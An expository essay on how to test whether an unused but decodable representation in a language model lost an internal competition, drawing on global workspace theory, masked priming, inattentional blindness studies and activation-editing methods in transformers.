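# Testing whether a decodable but unused representation lost an internal competition

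## The claim to be tested, and the background it needs

The psychologist Bernard Baars developed global workspace theory in the 1980s to explain why people can report and deliberately use only a small part of what their brains process. He proposed that the brain processes many things at once, but only a few enter a shared channel of limited capacity, where they become available to the rest of the system. The brain continues to process the others, but the person cannot talk about them or reason with them.

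Researchers who study artificial neural networks often find something that looks like this remainder, information that they can read from a network's internal activity but that the network's output does not seem to depend on. Some of this information may have lost an internal competition, but that is a stronger claim than saying it is unused, because information can go unused for reasons unrelated to competition. Testing the claim takes some knowledge of the theory it comes from and of the networks in question.

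### Global workspace theory

The architecture came from artificial intelligence. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, credit it to the modelling groups of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Those groups used "global workspace" to mean a short-lived common memory through which many specialised programs could solve a problem together. Baars asked how an enormous, parallel and mostly unconscious nervous system could produce a narrow, serial stream of consciousness.

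Baars (1997), in *In the Theatre of Consciousness*, answered by comparing the mind to a theatre. Working memory is the stage, attention is the spotlight, and only what is in the bright spot is conscious. The audience, sitting in the dark, consists of specialised unconscious processes, such as those for grammar, stored memories or practised movements. All of them receive what is in the bright spot, and each responds in its own way. This delivery of one content to many processes is the broadcast.

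The bright spot is small. Baars gives a figure of about seven separate items in working memory, or about four when people cannot rehearse them. In a later statement of the theory, Baars (2013) puts a conscious moment at one to four unrelated items and a broadcast at roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. Potential contents therefore compete to enter the bright spot. People who hear two stories at once, one in each ear, can follow only one. The meanings of a single word also compete. A reader who sees "focus" in a sentence notices only one of its meanings, although Baars argues that some of the others were active for a few tenths of a second before one prevailed.

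Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache based a proposal about neurons on the theatre metaphor. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the workspace as a network of cells with long-range connections, spread through the brain but densest in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex. The network amplifies one representation, sustains it and shares it across the cortex. A representation enters the workspace abruptly, when activity about 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears becomes strong, widespread and self-sustaining, which they call ignition. A stimulus exactly at the threshold of visibility or hearing can produce the full response on one trial and almost none on the next.

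A content can fail to enter the workspace in two ways. The stimulus may be too weak, so the activity it sets off in the specialised circuits for that kind of stimulus soon dies away. Alternatively, the stimulus may be strong enough but the workspace is busy with another content, and only in this case has the content lost to a rival. Dehaene and Naccache use this second kind of failure to explain inattentional blindness, which is the failure to report a clearly visible but unexpected object while attention is on another task. Sometimes a busy workspace only delays the second content by some hundreds of milliseconds.

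A content excluded from the workspace can still have some local influence, even though it is not generally available. In masked priming, for example, a stimulus that is flashed briefly and then masked still influences how people respond to a later, visible one.

Not everyone accepts the theory. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree on the predictions in advance and neutral researchers do the work. The researchers recorded brain activity from 256 people who looked at clearly visible pictures and letters. The neuronal version predicted ignition in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and again when it vanished. Prefrontal sites did respond when the image appeared, but the preregistered analysis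 found the predicted pair of responses at none of 655 prefrontal electrodes. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether a person was seeing a face or an object, but not which face or object, and they could barely tell which way it was turned. The competing theory, integrated information theory, also failed a central prediction, and the consortium declined to name a winner. These results weigh against the neuronal version's claims about the prefrontal cortex, which Baars and colleagues had never committed to. They provide little evidence about competition, since the participants saw one fully attended image at a time. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for further tests in monkeys and mice.

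### Access and experience

Theories of consciousness use the word "consciousness" in two senses, which van Rooyen (2026) separates in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*. The first is access, which a system has to a content when that content is available across the system for report and use. The second is phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, which a system has if there is anything it feels like to be that system.

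Access is a functional notion, so experiments can test whether a person, an animal or a program can report a content, reason with it and use it to guide a choice. How access relates to experience is disputed. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace, and they suspect that the demand for a further ingredient is left over from dualism. Their critics will reply that a system could have a workspace and feel nothing. We can ask whether a content lost a competition for access without settling this dispute. From here on, "losing" means being shut out of general use, which leaves open whether the system experiences that content, or anything at all.

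### How a transformer works

A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. Most current ones are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands of entries long. The vector at each position in the text is called the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its own output to it, so later layers can use the output of earlier ones. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) therefore describe the residual stream as a shared memory.

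A layer does its work in two steps. The first is attention. For each position the model computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, and uses them to bring in a weighted mixture of information from those places. The second step is a small network that works on each position separately. If h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream entering layer ℓ at position t, then, leaving out some rescaling,

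h(ℓ+1, t) = h(ℓ, t) + A(ℓ, t) + F(ℓ, t)

where the attention term A depends on the vectors at positions 1 to t, and F depends only on the vector at t once A has been added. Information never flows from a later position to an earlier one. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, which yields a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

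Given the text "Anna lives in Lisbon. Ben lives in Oslo. Ben's city is", a competent model will give "Oslo" the highest probability. But attention at the final position can reach both city names, so the vector there may well contain information about both. If it does, did Lisbon lose an internal competition to Oslo?

Every layer draws on the residual stream, but the theory requires a workspace to be scarce as well as shared, and a vector with thousands of entries can hold many contents at once. Transformers do have some scarcity, since the weights in each attention operation sum to one, as do the probabilities of the next token. If "Oslo" gains probability, other words must together lose some, but this can be explained without a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues also note that, unlike the brain, a transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and that within one pass information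 travels up through the layers once, without the loops that sustain activity in the cortex. Dehaene and Naccache add that all earlier tokens remain available to attention, however far back they are. A content that is unused at one position may therefore be used ten positions later, so any claim that a content lost must specify where in the text and at which layers.

### Reading an activation and changing it

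The numbers that a network computes internally are its activations, and researchers can do two quite different things with them.

Researchers can read a model's activations by recording the vector at some layer and position and working out what information it carries. They might use a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, or the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends on average to make the model output. These methods show what an outside observer can extract, but not whether any later layer extracts or uses the same information.

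Researchers can also change a model's internal vectors by removing a component or replacing it with its value from a run on a different text. They then let the remaining layers compute as usual and compare the output with that of the unedited run. An edit at one layer and position can affect only later layers at that position and the positions after it, so the choice of layer and position limits what the experiment can detect. As van Rooyen notes, a trained model with fixed weights is a deterministic function of its input, with no trial-to-trial variation. If two runs on the same text differ only by one edit, any difference in their next-token probabilities is therefore due to that edit. Neuroscientists would like to swap one conscious content for another in a brain, but according to Dehaene and Naccache they cannot yet do so.

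### Three claims in one

To claim that a representation lost an internal competition is to claim that it is present in the network, that the network does not use it, and that a rival displaced it. Each of these needs its own evidence. The order matters because calling a representation unused is only interesting if it is present, and one that the network uses has not lost.

Showing that a representation is present is a modest finding by itself. Robinson (2009), in *Exploring the “Global Workspace” of Consciousness*, counts representation in sensory networks as only the first of three conditions for information to become conscious in humans. A representation that is present but unreported may also still be in use. Someone reading on a moving bus shifts their weight whenever the driver brakes and never notices doing it. Their nervous system represents the tilt of the bus and uses it, but they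 don't report it. Similarly, a model may rely on content it never mentions.

Disuse is harder to define, because few contents in a brain or a network have no effect at all, so the definition has to name the effects that count. A content is unused if removing or replacing it leaves a stated set of behaviours unchanged within a stated margin. In the example, a researcher might replace the pattern that stands for Lisbon at the final position with the corresponding pattern for Madrid. If the probability of "Oslo" then changed by less than one percentage point, that would show disuse for this question at this position. The same replacement might have changed the answer if the text had asked for Anna's city.

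Content can also go unused when nothing competes with it. A cook boiling an egg knows where the flour is, but she doesn't use that knowledge because a boiled egg needs no flour. The same could be true of Lisbon. The question was about Ben, so the model may have had no need to use Anna's city, and that would not mean Lisbon lost a competition.

A content loses an internal competition when it is present and usable, but a rival holding the shared channel keeps it out of general use. For example, a father is listening to the weather forecast when his daughter starts to tell him about her day. He answers her, and a minute later he cannot say whether it is going to rain. The forecast reached his ears and he had a use for it, and he could have said if she had kept quiet. The evidence for such a loss has to come from the counterfactual. Weakening the rival while leaving everything else unchanged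 should bring the content into use in more than one way. If weakening "Oslo" only raised the probability of "Lisbon" as the next word, the reason could be that next-word probabilities must sum to one.

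## What masked stimuli do without being seen

Masked priming experiments show how far the brain processes a word or digit that a person does not see, and how the unseen stimulus can still affect the person's behavior.

### One trial, step by step

*The neural bases of subliminal priming* (Dehaene, 2003) describes the usual sequence of a masked priming trial, which takes about a second. A jumble of symbols appears on a screen. A word, called the prime, replaces it for 10 to 50 milliseconds, and then a second jumble covers the prime. Between 60 and 120 milliseconds after the prime first appeared, another word, called the target, appears in the same place and stays for about half a second. People report seeing the jumbles and the target but not the prime.

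Participants respond only to the target, but the researcher varies how the prime relates to it. For instance, people respond faster when the prime and the target are the same word than when they differ. Some information about the prime must therefore have reached the processes that produce the response.

The researcher also has to check that people cannot see the prime. In a separate test, people answer a question about the prime itself, such as which of two words it was. When the prime lasts 29 milliseconds, they typically choose correctly about half the time, as they would by guessing.

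### Unseen numbers

In 1998 Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues used this method to test how far the brain processes an unseen number. Participants decided whether a target number was larger or smaller than 5 and pressed a button with the left or right hand. Halfway through, they switched which hand they used for each answer. The primes and targets were 1, 4, 6 and 9, written as digits or as words. On congruent trials the prime and target were on the same side of 5, so they corresponded to the same button, while on incongruent trials they corresponded to different buttons. People responded 24 milliseconds faster on congruent trials.

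They did so even though participants in two visibility tests could not reliably tell whether a prime had appeared or distinguish a prime digit from a random string (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021, *Number processing outside awareness*).

The researchers also measured activity in the motor cortex. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, so comparing the two sides shows which hand a person is preparing to use. Brain scans and scalp electrodes both detected activity on the side controlling the hand that would have been correct for the prime. The electrodes, which are much faster, also showed that the prime first produced a small bias towards one hand, and the far larger response to the target then overrode it. On an incongruent trial, the participant had therefore briefly begun to prepare the wrong hand in response to a number they had not seen.

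An outside observer averaging over enough trials could therefore tell from motor cortex activity whether the unseen primes had been above or below 5. The primes' effect on response times depended on the same property.

It is harder to tell whether the participants' brains had worked out what the numbers meant. The participants had seen the same few numbers as targets over and over, and they might simply have learned to link each shape to a button. Sackur (2008) describes how this objection became central to the dispute. Abrams and Greenwald had shown that such learning happens. After people had repeatedly judged the visible words "smut" and "bile" to be unpleasant, the unseen prime "smile" also pushed them towards "unpleasant", because they were responding to fragments of the old words rather than to the meaning of the new one.

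Dehaene answers this objection with several later experiments. The congruity effect remained when he and Naccache used primes that never appeared as targets, which people could not have linked to a button, although he mentions one failure to replicate this. People were also faster when 9 followed 9 than when 9 followed 6, even though both primes called for the same button. This advantage was just as large when the prime was the word "nine", and it shrank gradually as the difference in value between prime and target grew. When the two had the same value, brain scans showed reduced activity in the intraparietal sulci, two folds of the parietal cortex that are active when people work with quantities. These areas must therefore respond differently to an unseen 9 and an unseen 6.

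This is a good case for numbers but a weaker one for words in general, because digits are among the most familiar symbols and each stands for exactly one quantity.

### How much information an unseen prime provides

An average difference of 24 milliseconds in response time can make it seem that the brain processes the prime better than it does. Zerweck and colleagues illustrate this with newborn babies. Boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average. Anyone who weighed 3,000 of each would easily detect the difference, but someone who guessed the sex of a single baby from its weight would be right only about 55 percent of the time. Similarly, priming experiments average response times over many trials, while visibility tests measure how often people classify individual primes correctly. The same small amount of information may therefore produce a clear priming effect and a poor score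 on the visibility test.

To compare the two fairly, Zerweck and colleagues put both on a single scale, the sensitivity index d′:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

If the task is to judge whether each prime is larger or smaller than 5, H is the share of larger primes that someone correctly calls larger, and F is the share of smaller primes that they wrongly call larger. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. In the visibility test, the participants classified the primes themselves. For the priming task, the researchers labelled the faster half of each participant's trials "congruent" and the slower half "incongruent", then counted how often the labels were right.

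They then repeated the number experiment with 18 people, and varied the contrast and duration of the prime in two further experiments. People again responded faster on congruent trials. But the response times never contained more information about the prime than people's direct answers did, and they contained less when the prime was easy to see.

The priming effect is real, but these experiments do not support the claim that the brain has information about the prime that the person's guesses don't use. Researchers also still disagree about whether participants in such studies were unaware of the stimuli, as Prieto, Montoro and colleagues (2025) note in *In Search of an Integrative Method to Study Unconscious Processing*.

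### Where seen and unseen stimuli diverge

The number experiment kept every prime hidden. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) examined what changes when a stimulus becomes visible, moving a digit across the threshold by changing only the delay before the mask. Twelve participants saw a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of surrounding letters that began 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit appeared. After each trial, they said whether the digit was larger or smaller than 5 and rated how visible it had been.

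Most visibility ratings fell near one end of the scale or the other, and the share of trials on which people saw the digit rose steeply between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds, with a midpoint at about 44. Accuracy in comparing the digit with 5 followed a similar S-shaped curve, with a midpoint at about 41. But at delays of 50 and 66 milliseconds, people compared the digit with 5 better than chance even when they said they had not seen it.

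Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response on every trial. The researchers subtracted the response to the mask alone, leaving mostly the response to the digit. Two early waves hardly changed with the delay. Two others, starting roughly 115 and 180 milliseconds after the digit appeared, grew as the delay lengthened, but without the sudden jump seen in the visibility ratings. Only a late wave followed the same S-shaped curve as the ratings. It began at about 270 milliseconds and spread across frontal, parietal and temporal cortex, much as the neuronal version of workspace theory predicts for ignition.

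A longer delay makes the digit visible, but it also gives the visual system more time before the mask arrives. Del Cul and colleagues therefore also compared trials where people saw the digit with trials where they missed it, all at a delay of 50 milliseconds. Nine of the twelve people had enough trials of both kinds. Their brain activity was the same on both until about 270 milliseconds, then stronger when they saw the digit. Because the stimulus was identical, this is better evidence than the first comparison that the late activity goes with being able to report the digit.

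Compared with trials that had only a mask, unseen digits increased activity at almost every stage. They even produced a weak late wave, which fell towards zero within about 500 milliseconds. Late frontal activity therefore does not always mean that the person saw something.

The recordings also show what looks like competition. As the delay between digit and mask grew, the early response to the digit became stronger and the response to the mask became weaker, in overlapping parts of the visual and parietal cortex. One of the waves started at a fixed time after the digit and stopped at a fixed time after the mask, as though the mask had cut it off. But this apparent competition occurs early in vision, before anything has entered the workspace. According to the theory, a heavily masked digit is usually too weak to enter the workspace, so masked stimuli are poor evidence about what happens when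 one strong content keeps another out.

Scalp electrodes also show only roughly where activity occurs. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from electrodes implanted for medical reasons in the brains of ten epilepsy patients. The patients judged the emotional tone of words shown for 29 milliseconds. In half of the conditions a mask followed the word, and blank screens in place of the words served as controls. The patients judged unmasked words well, with an average d′ of 2.24, but performed at about chance on masked words, with an average d′ of 0.02.

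The masked words had an effect at 43 of the 176 recording sites, compared with 121 for visible words. At first the two kinds of word produced very similar activity, which began to diverge at about 215 milliseconds in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, at 275 in the temporal lobe and at 347 in the frontal lobe. The effect at a site lasted an average of 60 milliseconds for masked words and 378 for visible words. Distant sites began to oscillate in step between 300 and 500 milliseconds, but only when the word was visible.

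The contrast was sharpest in the frontal lobe, where 18 of 19 sites responded to visible words and 6 to masked ones. All 19 sites were in two patients, though, and none was in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, one of the areas that matter most to the theory. Gaillard and colleagues also acknowledge that a masked word is a poorer stimulus than an unmasked one, and that the patients could do their task only with words they saw. Some of the differences may therefore reflect the quality of the stimulus or the work of making the judgement.

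### How long the trace lasts

Gaillard and colleagues expected from workspace theory that activity from masked words would die away quickly. Most of it did, but about a quarter of the effects they found for masked words were still present 600 to 700 milliseconds after the word appeared. They suggest that small local circuits may have kept the activity going, although their measures of communication between sites showed no sign of this after 300 milliseconds. They also suggest that the patients, who were trying hard to make out the words, may have prolonged the activity by paying attention.

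Either way, duration alone is a poor guide to whether a content has become generally available. The researchers found the late activity by comparing words with blank screens, so it shows that a word had been there. But the patients had to judge the word's emotional tone, and this comparison doesn't show that the late activity carried any information about tone. The late activity therefore shouldn't be treated as information that the patients had and failed to use.

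A behavioural experiment gives a different view of how long traces last. Pang and Elntib (2021), in *Strongly masked content retained in memory made accessible through repetition*, showed 40 people a letter for about 21 milliseconds between masks, either once or several times in a row. Participants named the letter correctly on 11.9 percent of trials after one showing and 48.9 percent after ten. Their ratings of how clearly they had seen it also rose.

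The gain shrank as the showings were spaced further apart. It was mostly gone at 200 to 400 milliseconds and almost entirely gone beyond 700 milliseconds. Pang and Elntib conclude that some trace of each letter outlasts its mask for a few hundred milliseconds and adds to the next showing. If repetition had only given people more chances to catch the letter, ten showings should have helped at any spacing. A second experiment with 15 people and stronger masks gave similar results.

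Pang and Elntib's result is good evidence that a mask leaves some trace of what came before it. It is weaker evidence about unseen stimuli, because people did better after a single showing than the roughly 4 percent expected from guessing among 26 letters. Pang and Elntib measured only behaviour, so they cannot say what in the brain held the trace. Their most useful finding for the present question is that a barely visible content became reportable once it had more support.

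Other experiments give widely different estimates of how long an unseen stimulus can affect behaviour. In *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) found that an unseen word influenced judgements of a later word's meaning only if the later word followed within about 100 milliseconds. When both words were visible, the pair also affected the response to the next pair, but it did not when the first word was unseen.

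In *Subliminal Visual Priming*, Bar and Biederman (1998) found that masked pictures helped people name the same pictures about 15 minutes later. They first flashed pictures of objects so briefly that people could name only 13.5 percent of them and did no better than chance on a forced-choice test of the rest. When the same pictures appeared again some 20 trials later, people named 34.5 percent. There was no such advantage when the second picture showed a differently shaped object with the same name.

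Both results can be right. Greenwald and colleagues measured the effect of a word's meaning, whereas the lasting effect in Bar and Biederman's experiment was specific to an object's shape. The meaning that an unseen word activates may fade within a fraction of a second, while changes in the visual system persist for much longer. Anyone who says that unseen contents are short-lived should therefore specify which property of the content they mean and which behaviour they tested.

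### What unseen primes can and cannot do

In most of these experiments, the unseen stimulus only nudges a response the person is already prepared to make. In the number task, participants learned which hand to use for which numbers before any prime appeared. This assignment was arbitrary and changed halfway through, so the prime must have acted through temporary connections set up by the task. This effect is more flexible than a reflex, but the flexibility came from instructions the participants had consciously understood.

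Unseen primes also need a person's attention at the moment they appear. Naccache, Blandin and Dehaene (2002) showed people the same pairs of numbers at times they could or could not predict. Priming occurred only when people could focus on the moment the pair appeared. These results conflict with the older view that unseen words have their effects automatically, whatever the person is doing.

None of these experiments shows a person freely describing an unseen prime, reasoning from it, or using it for a purpose they adopt only afterwards. Access would add roughly these abilities. The distinction is not completely firm, since Pang and Elntib cite studies that suggest people can hold on to an unseen stimulus for a while and then use it in a task.

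There is also evidence that unseen primes can interfere with control of the task itself, which researchers had often attributed only to conscious processes. In *Unconscious Activation of the Cognitive Control System in the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Lau and Passingham (2007) told people at the start of each trial to prepare to judge either the sound or the meaning of a coming word. On some trials a hidden prime cued the other task, and people then performed worse, although they identified these primes no better than chance. An unseen stimulus can thus disturb which task a person prepares for, though here it did so by calling up one of two tasks that the participants already knew.

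*Behavior in Oblivion*, a review of research on subliminal priming (Jacobs and Sack, 2012), cites a study reporting that hidden images of the national flag influenced participants' political views and how they voted. That claim goes well beyond speeding up a button press, and it would need much stronger support than the number experiments provide.

These effects are narrow, but they matter for claims that a representation is unused. If Dehaene and his colleagues had only asked people what they saw, they would have concluded that the primes did nothing. They found the effect because they measured differences in response time of less than a tenth of a second, in a task where the prime was relevant. Similarly, removing a representation from a language model might shift the probabilities of other words without changing the most likely next word.

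### Recording activity and disrupting it

The brain recordings show that information about unseen stimuli is present, but not which of the recorded activity produces the behavioural effect. Del Cul and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers could partly identify strongly masked stimuli from activity in V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex. Two stimuli may produce different activity on average and still be very hard to tell apart on a single trial. Even if identification were perfect, the motor cortex might be using something else that occurs alongside the activity the researchers read.

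Jacobs and Sack point out that recordings of this kind cannot show that a brain area is necessary. Showing that requires interfering with the area, usually with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse applied outside the skull briefly disrupts activity in the cortex below.

In one experiment, Jacobs and Sack replaced the mask with such a pulse, aimed at the early visual cortex. A pulse 80 or 100 milliseconds after the prime made people worse at recognising the prime and reduced its influence on their response to the target. They then tried pulses from 80 milliseconds before the prime to 300 milliseconds after it, in steps of 20 milliseconds, and asked people how well they had seen the prime. Recognition, reported awareness and priming all fell at similar pulse times, and they found no time at which a pulse reduced awareness but left priming intact.

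The prime was often visible in these experiments, so on their own they provide little evidence about unseen primes. But Jacobs and Sack also report a study in which a visual mask hid the prime completely, and a pulse to the early visual cortex still interfered with priming. This counts against the suggestion that unseen stimuli affect behaviour through a separate pathway that bypasses the early visual cortex, and indicates that at least some of the activity there is used.

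The method is crude, though, because a pulse disrupts whatever the area is doing at that moment, including its response to the target if the target has already appeared. The nearest equivalent in a transformer would be to scramble a layer's whole output to test whether the model used the pattern for Lisbon. To show that the small bias in the motor cortex causes the 24-millisecond effect, a researcher would have to remove that bias without changing the rest of the response to the prime. The bias is at least a plausible cause, because it lies on the pathway that controls the hand and is in the direction that the effect would require. Gaillard and colleagues found activity 600 milliseconds after a masked word, but there is no comparable link between that activity and anything the patients did. It could be in use somewhere, or it could be left over from earlier processing.

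## What happens to visible objects that people fail to notice

The object that people miss in inattentional blindness is large and clear, unlike a heavily masked word, and people who are not busy see it easily. Dehaene and his colleagues call such a stimulus "preconscious" because it lacks only attention. They call a stimulus "subliminal" if it is too weak to enter the workspace even with attention. If the brain holds contents that lost an internal competition, they should be among the preconscious ones.

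### Umbrellas, gorillas and crosses

The best-known experiments grew out of the psychologist Ulric Neisser's work in the 1970s, which *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) describes. Viewers watched a film of two basketball games, one superimposed on the other, and pressed a key whenever one of the teams made a pass. After about 30 seconds, a woman carrying an open umbrella took about four seconds to walk across the screen. Only 6 of 28 viewers reported her, even when the researchers asked them directly. Viewers with no task always noticed her.

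Some psychologists suspected that people missed the woman because the superimposed films made everyone look partly transparent. Simons and Chabris therefore also filmed both teams together with a single camera. In one version, as Simons recounts in *Failures of Awareness*, a woman in a gorilla suit walked in among the players, faced the camera, thumped her chest and left after nine seconds. Half of the people counting the white team's passes missed her. According to *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, people missed the event 46 percent of the time across the umbrella and gorilla versions combined.

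Experts can also miss visible objects, even during a task they know well. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules. The last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 83 percent of the radiologists did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

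Arien Mack and Irvin Rock developed a briefer version that is easier to control. People judge which arm of a large cross is longer, and on the fourth trial an unexpected object appears with the cross. Simons and Chabris report that about 25 percent of people miss the object when they are looking at the cross and the object is slightly to one side. About 75 percent miss it when the object appears exactly where they are looking and the cross is slightly to one side. But people usually notice their own name, and they tend to miss it if one letter is changed. The brain must therefore process at least some unattended words far enough to tell one name from another before determining whether the person will notice them.

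### How a task could keep an object out

Viewers who didn't have the rival task of counting passes could report the umbrella woman, which is close to the counterfactual that a claim of competition needs. But besides filling the workspace, counting passes also determines where people look and which colours and movements matter to them.

An object could therefore lose in at least two ways. *A theory of consciousness from a theoretical computer science perspective* describes an idealised machine with a small workspace and applies it to the gorilla film. The machine's visual processor assigns high intensities to players in white and very low ones to anything black, so the gorilla has little chance of entering the workspace. The same paper cites simulations of a different process, in which activity that has already ignited blocks new sensory input. The gorilla's signal is weakened before it reaches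 the workspace in the first case, whereas in the second it arrives at full strength but is blocked because the workspace is occupied. Briefly clearing the workspace would therefore let the gorilla in only in the second case.

There is good evidence that turning down happens. In one experiment from *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people counted how often either the black or the white squares in a moving display bounced off its edges. An extra shape then crossed the display for five seconds. 29 percent of people missed it when it had the colour they were tracking, and 87 percent missed it when it had the other colour. Everyone was doing the same kind of counting, so a full workspace alone cannot explain the difference.

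Expectation also affects whether people notice an object. In Mack and Rock's procedure, people usually detect the object on the next trial, after the researchers' question has alerted them to it, even though they are still judging the cross. The task must therefore leave room for a second content when people know to look for one. Wood and Simons (2019), in *Now or never*, found that people who noticed an unexpected object did so soon after it appeared, and that doubling or tripling its time on screen barely improved the chances of noticing it. The extra time should have helped more if unnoticed objects simply entered the workspace once the task left a gap.

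All this still fits a broad idea of competition, in which a task favours some contents over others. It gives less support to the narrower claim that one particular content kept the gorilla out of the workspace by occupying it.

### Brain responses to unnoticed shapes

In 2012 Michael Pitts, Antígona Martínez and Steven Hillyard recorded EEG from people doing a demanding task while short line segments in the background sometimes lined up to form a shape. After the first phase, the researchers asked whether people had noticed any shapes, and many had not. The second phase repeated the same task and displays, but people now saw the shapes because the questions had alerted them. In the third phase, the task was about the shapes.

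The researchers compared responses to shapes with responses to randomly oriented lines. In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014) summarise that a difference over the back of the head, at about 160 to 220 milliseconds, appeared in all three phases, including in people who had not noticed the shapes. They take it to reflect the joining of separate lines into a contour. A second difference, at about 200 to 300 milliseconds, appeared only in the two phases where people were aware of the shapes. Still later responses appeared only in the third phase, when people needed the shapes for their task.

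In the second phase, people could say afterwards that they had seen the shapes, yet the late activity that the neuronal workspace theory links to ignition was missing. This is a problem for using the late wave as a sign of access. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* (2022) reports a similar pattern. An early response distinguished perceived from unperceived stimuli whether or not people had to report them, while the later waves were larger when they did. The late wave may therefore depend on a content being used rather than on its being available, so its absence is weak evidence that the content lost the competition.

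Nartker and colleagues also cite recordings by Vandenbroucke and colleagues (2014) that used Kanizsa figures. In these figures, notched discs create the illusion of a shape with edges that are not there. People who did not notice the figures still showed the neural signature of the illusion. Masking appears to limit processing more than inattention does. *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context* reports that illusory edges did not form when a mask hid the discs, although it acknowledges conflicting results, some of them from a patient with brain damage. Processing is limited under inattention too. An earlier brain-scanning study found no difference between responses to unnoticed words and responses to unnoticed strings of meaningless letters.

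*Latent Memory of Unattended Stimuli Reactivated by Practice* compared inattention with masking, using figures that stood out from a textured background. Visual areas responded more strongly to the figures in people whose attention was elsewhere than in a separate group who saw the figures masked. But within the inattention group, the response to a figure did not reliably differ from the response to plain texture (p = 0.09). The comparison supports the idea that inattention leaves more of the content intact than a mask does, but each group had only about a dozen people.

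An unnoticed object may also affect behaviour. Moore and Egeth (1997) found that background dots could bias people's judgements of which of two lines was longer, even when people could not report the pattern the dots formed. Other researchers have replicated this, but in a meta-analysis of research on such effects, Nobre, de Melo and Shanks (2022) found publication bias and, after correcting for it, no longer found an overall effect. If the influence is real, the brain uses these patterns even though people cannot report them.

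### When people say they noticed nothing

In most of these studies, researchers ask participants whether they noticed anything unusual and count those who answer "no" as having missed the object. A person who answers "no" may have seen nothing, or seen something but not been sure enough to say "yes".

Suppose each viewer finishes a trial with some amount of evidence that an extra object appeared. The evidence averages 2 when the object is there and 0 when it is not, and in both cases it varies among viewers with a standard deviation of 1. Viewers who say "yes" whenever their evidence exceeds 1 will report the object 84 percent of the time when it is there and 16 percent of the time when it is not. More cautious viewers, who require 1.5, will report it 69 percent of the time when it is there and 7 percent when it is not. The cautious group misses the object about twice as often, 31 percent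 rather than 16, although both groups had the same evidence.

The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, d′, which is 2 for both groups. The amount of evidence that people require is their criterion. If H is the share of "yes" answers when the object is there, and F the share when it is not, then

c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

measures how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between the averages. It is 0 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, and a positive value means reluctance to say "yes".

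To calculate either number, researchers must also question people who were shown no extra object. Nartker and colleagues did this, apparently for the first time in this field. In their largest experiment, with 10,830 people, 71 percent said "yes" when an orange or green shape had crossed the display and 7 percent said "yes" when nothing had. That gives a d′ of 2.01 and a c of 0.45, almost the same as for the cautious group in the example. Researchers who defend the standard method also note, in a reply to reviewers published by Peer Community In, that people tend to say "yes" only when they are fairly sure.

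However, those two percentages cannot show whether the people who said "no" saw anything. The total would also be 71 percent if 69 percent of viewers had seen the shape perfectly and the rest had seen nothing but said "yes" 7 percent of the time. The follow-up questions are more informative.

In Nartker and colleagues' first experiment, a red line appeared on one side of the screen while 374 people judged a cross, and 107 of them said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 64 percent of those 107 chose correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the largest experiment, the 2,339 people who had noticed nothing were slightly better than chance at identifying the colour of the shape they had missed (d′ of 0.12, equivalent to about 52 percent correct) and its form (d′ of 0.23, about 54 percent), but not which side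 it had been on.

In a review published alongside the paper, one reviewer argued that for every person who guessed wrong, another must have guessed right by luck, so only the surplus of right answers would come from people who had really seen something. This correction would lower the rate of blindness in the first experiment from 29 to 21 percent and barely change it in the largest experiment. Most of the people who said "no" would still have been blind to the object. Nartker and colleagues reply that the calculation assumes that each person either saw the object or did not, whereas they think that perception comes in degrees. *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load* gives them some support, since a demanding second task in that study made people's awareness of a scene more graded.

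The strongest disagreement is about 204 people in another experiment who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. As a group, they still located the line better than chance (d′ = 0.34). But 18 of them also reported high confidence about which side the line was on, and 14 of those were right. The reviewer thought these answers were contradictory and probably came from careless reading, and expected the effect to disappear without them. Nartker and colleagues reply that someone can be sure they saw nothing and also sure that, if anything was there, it was on the left. They add that very few of the people who had confidently said "yes" gave answers suggesting they had misread the scale.

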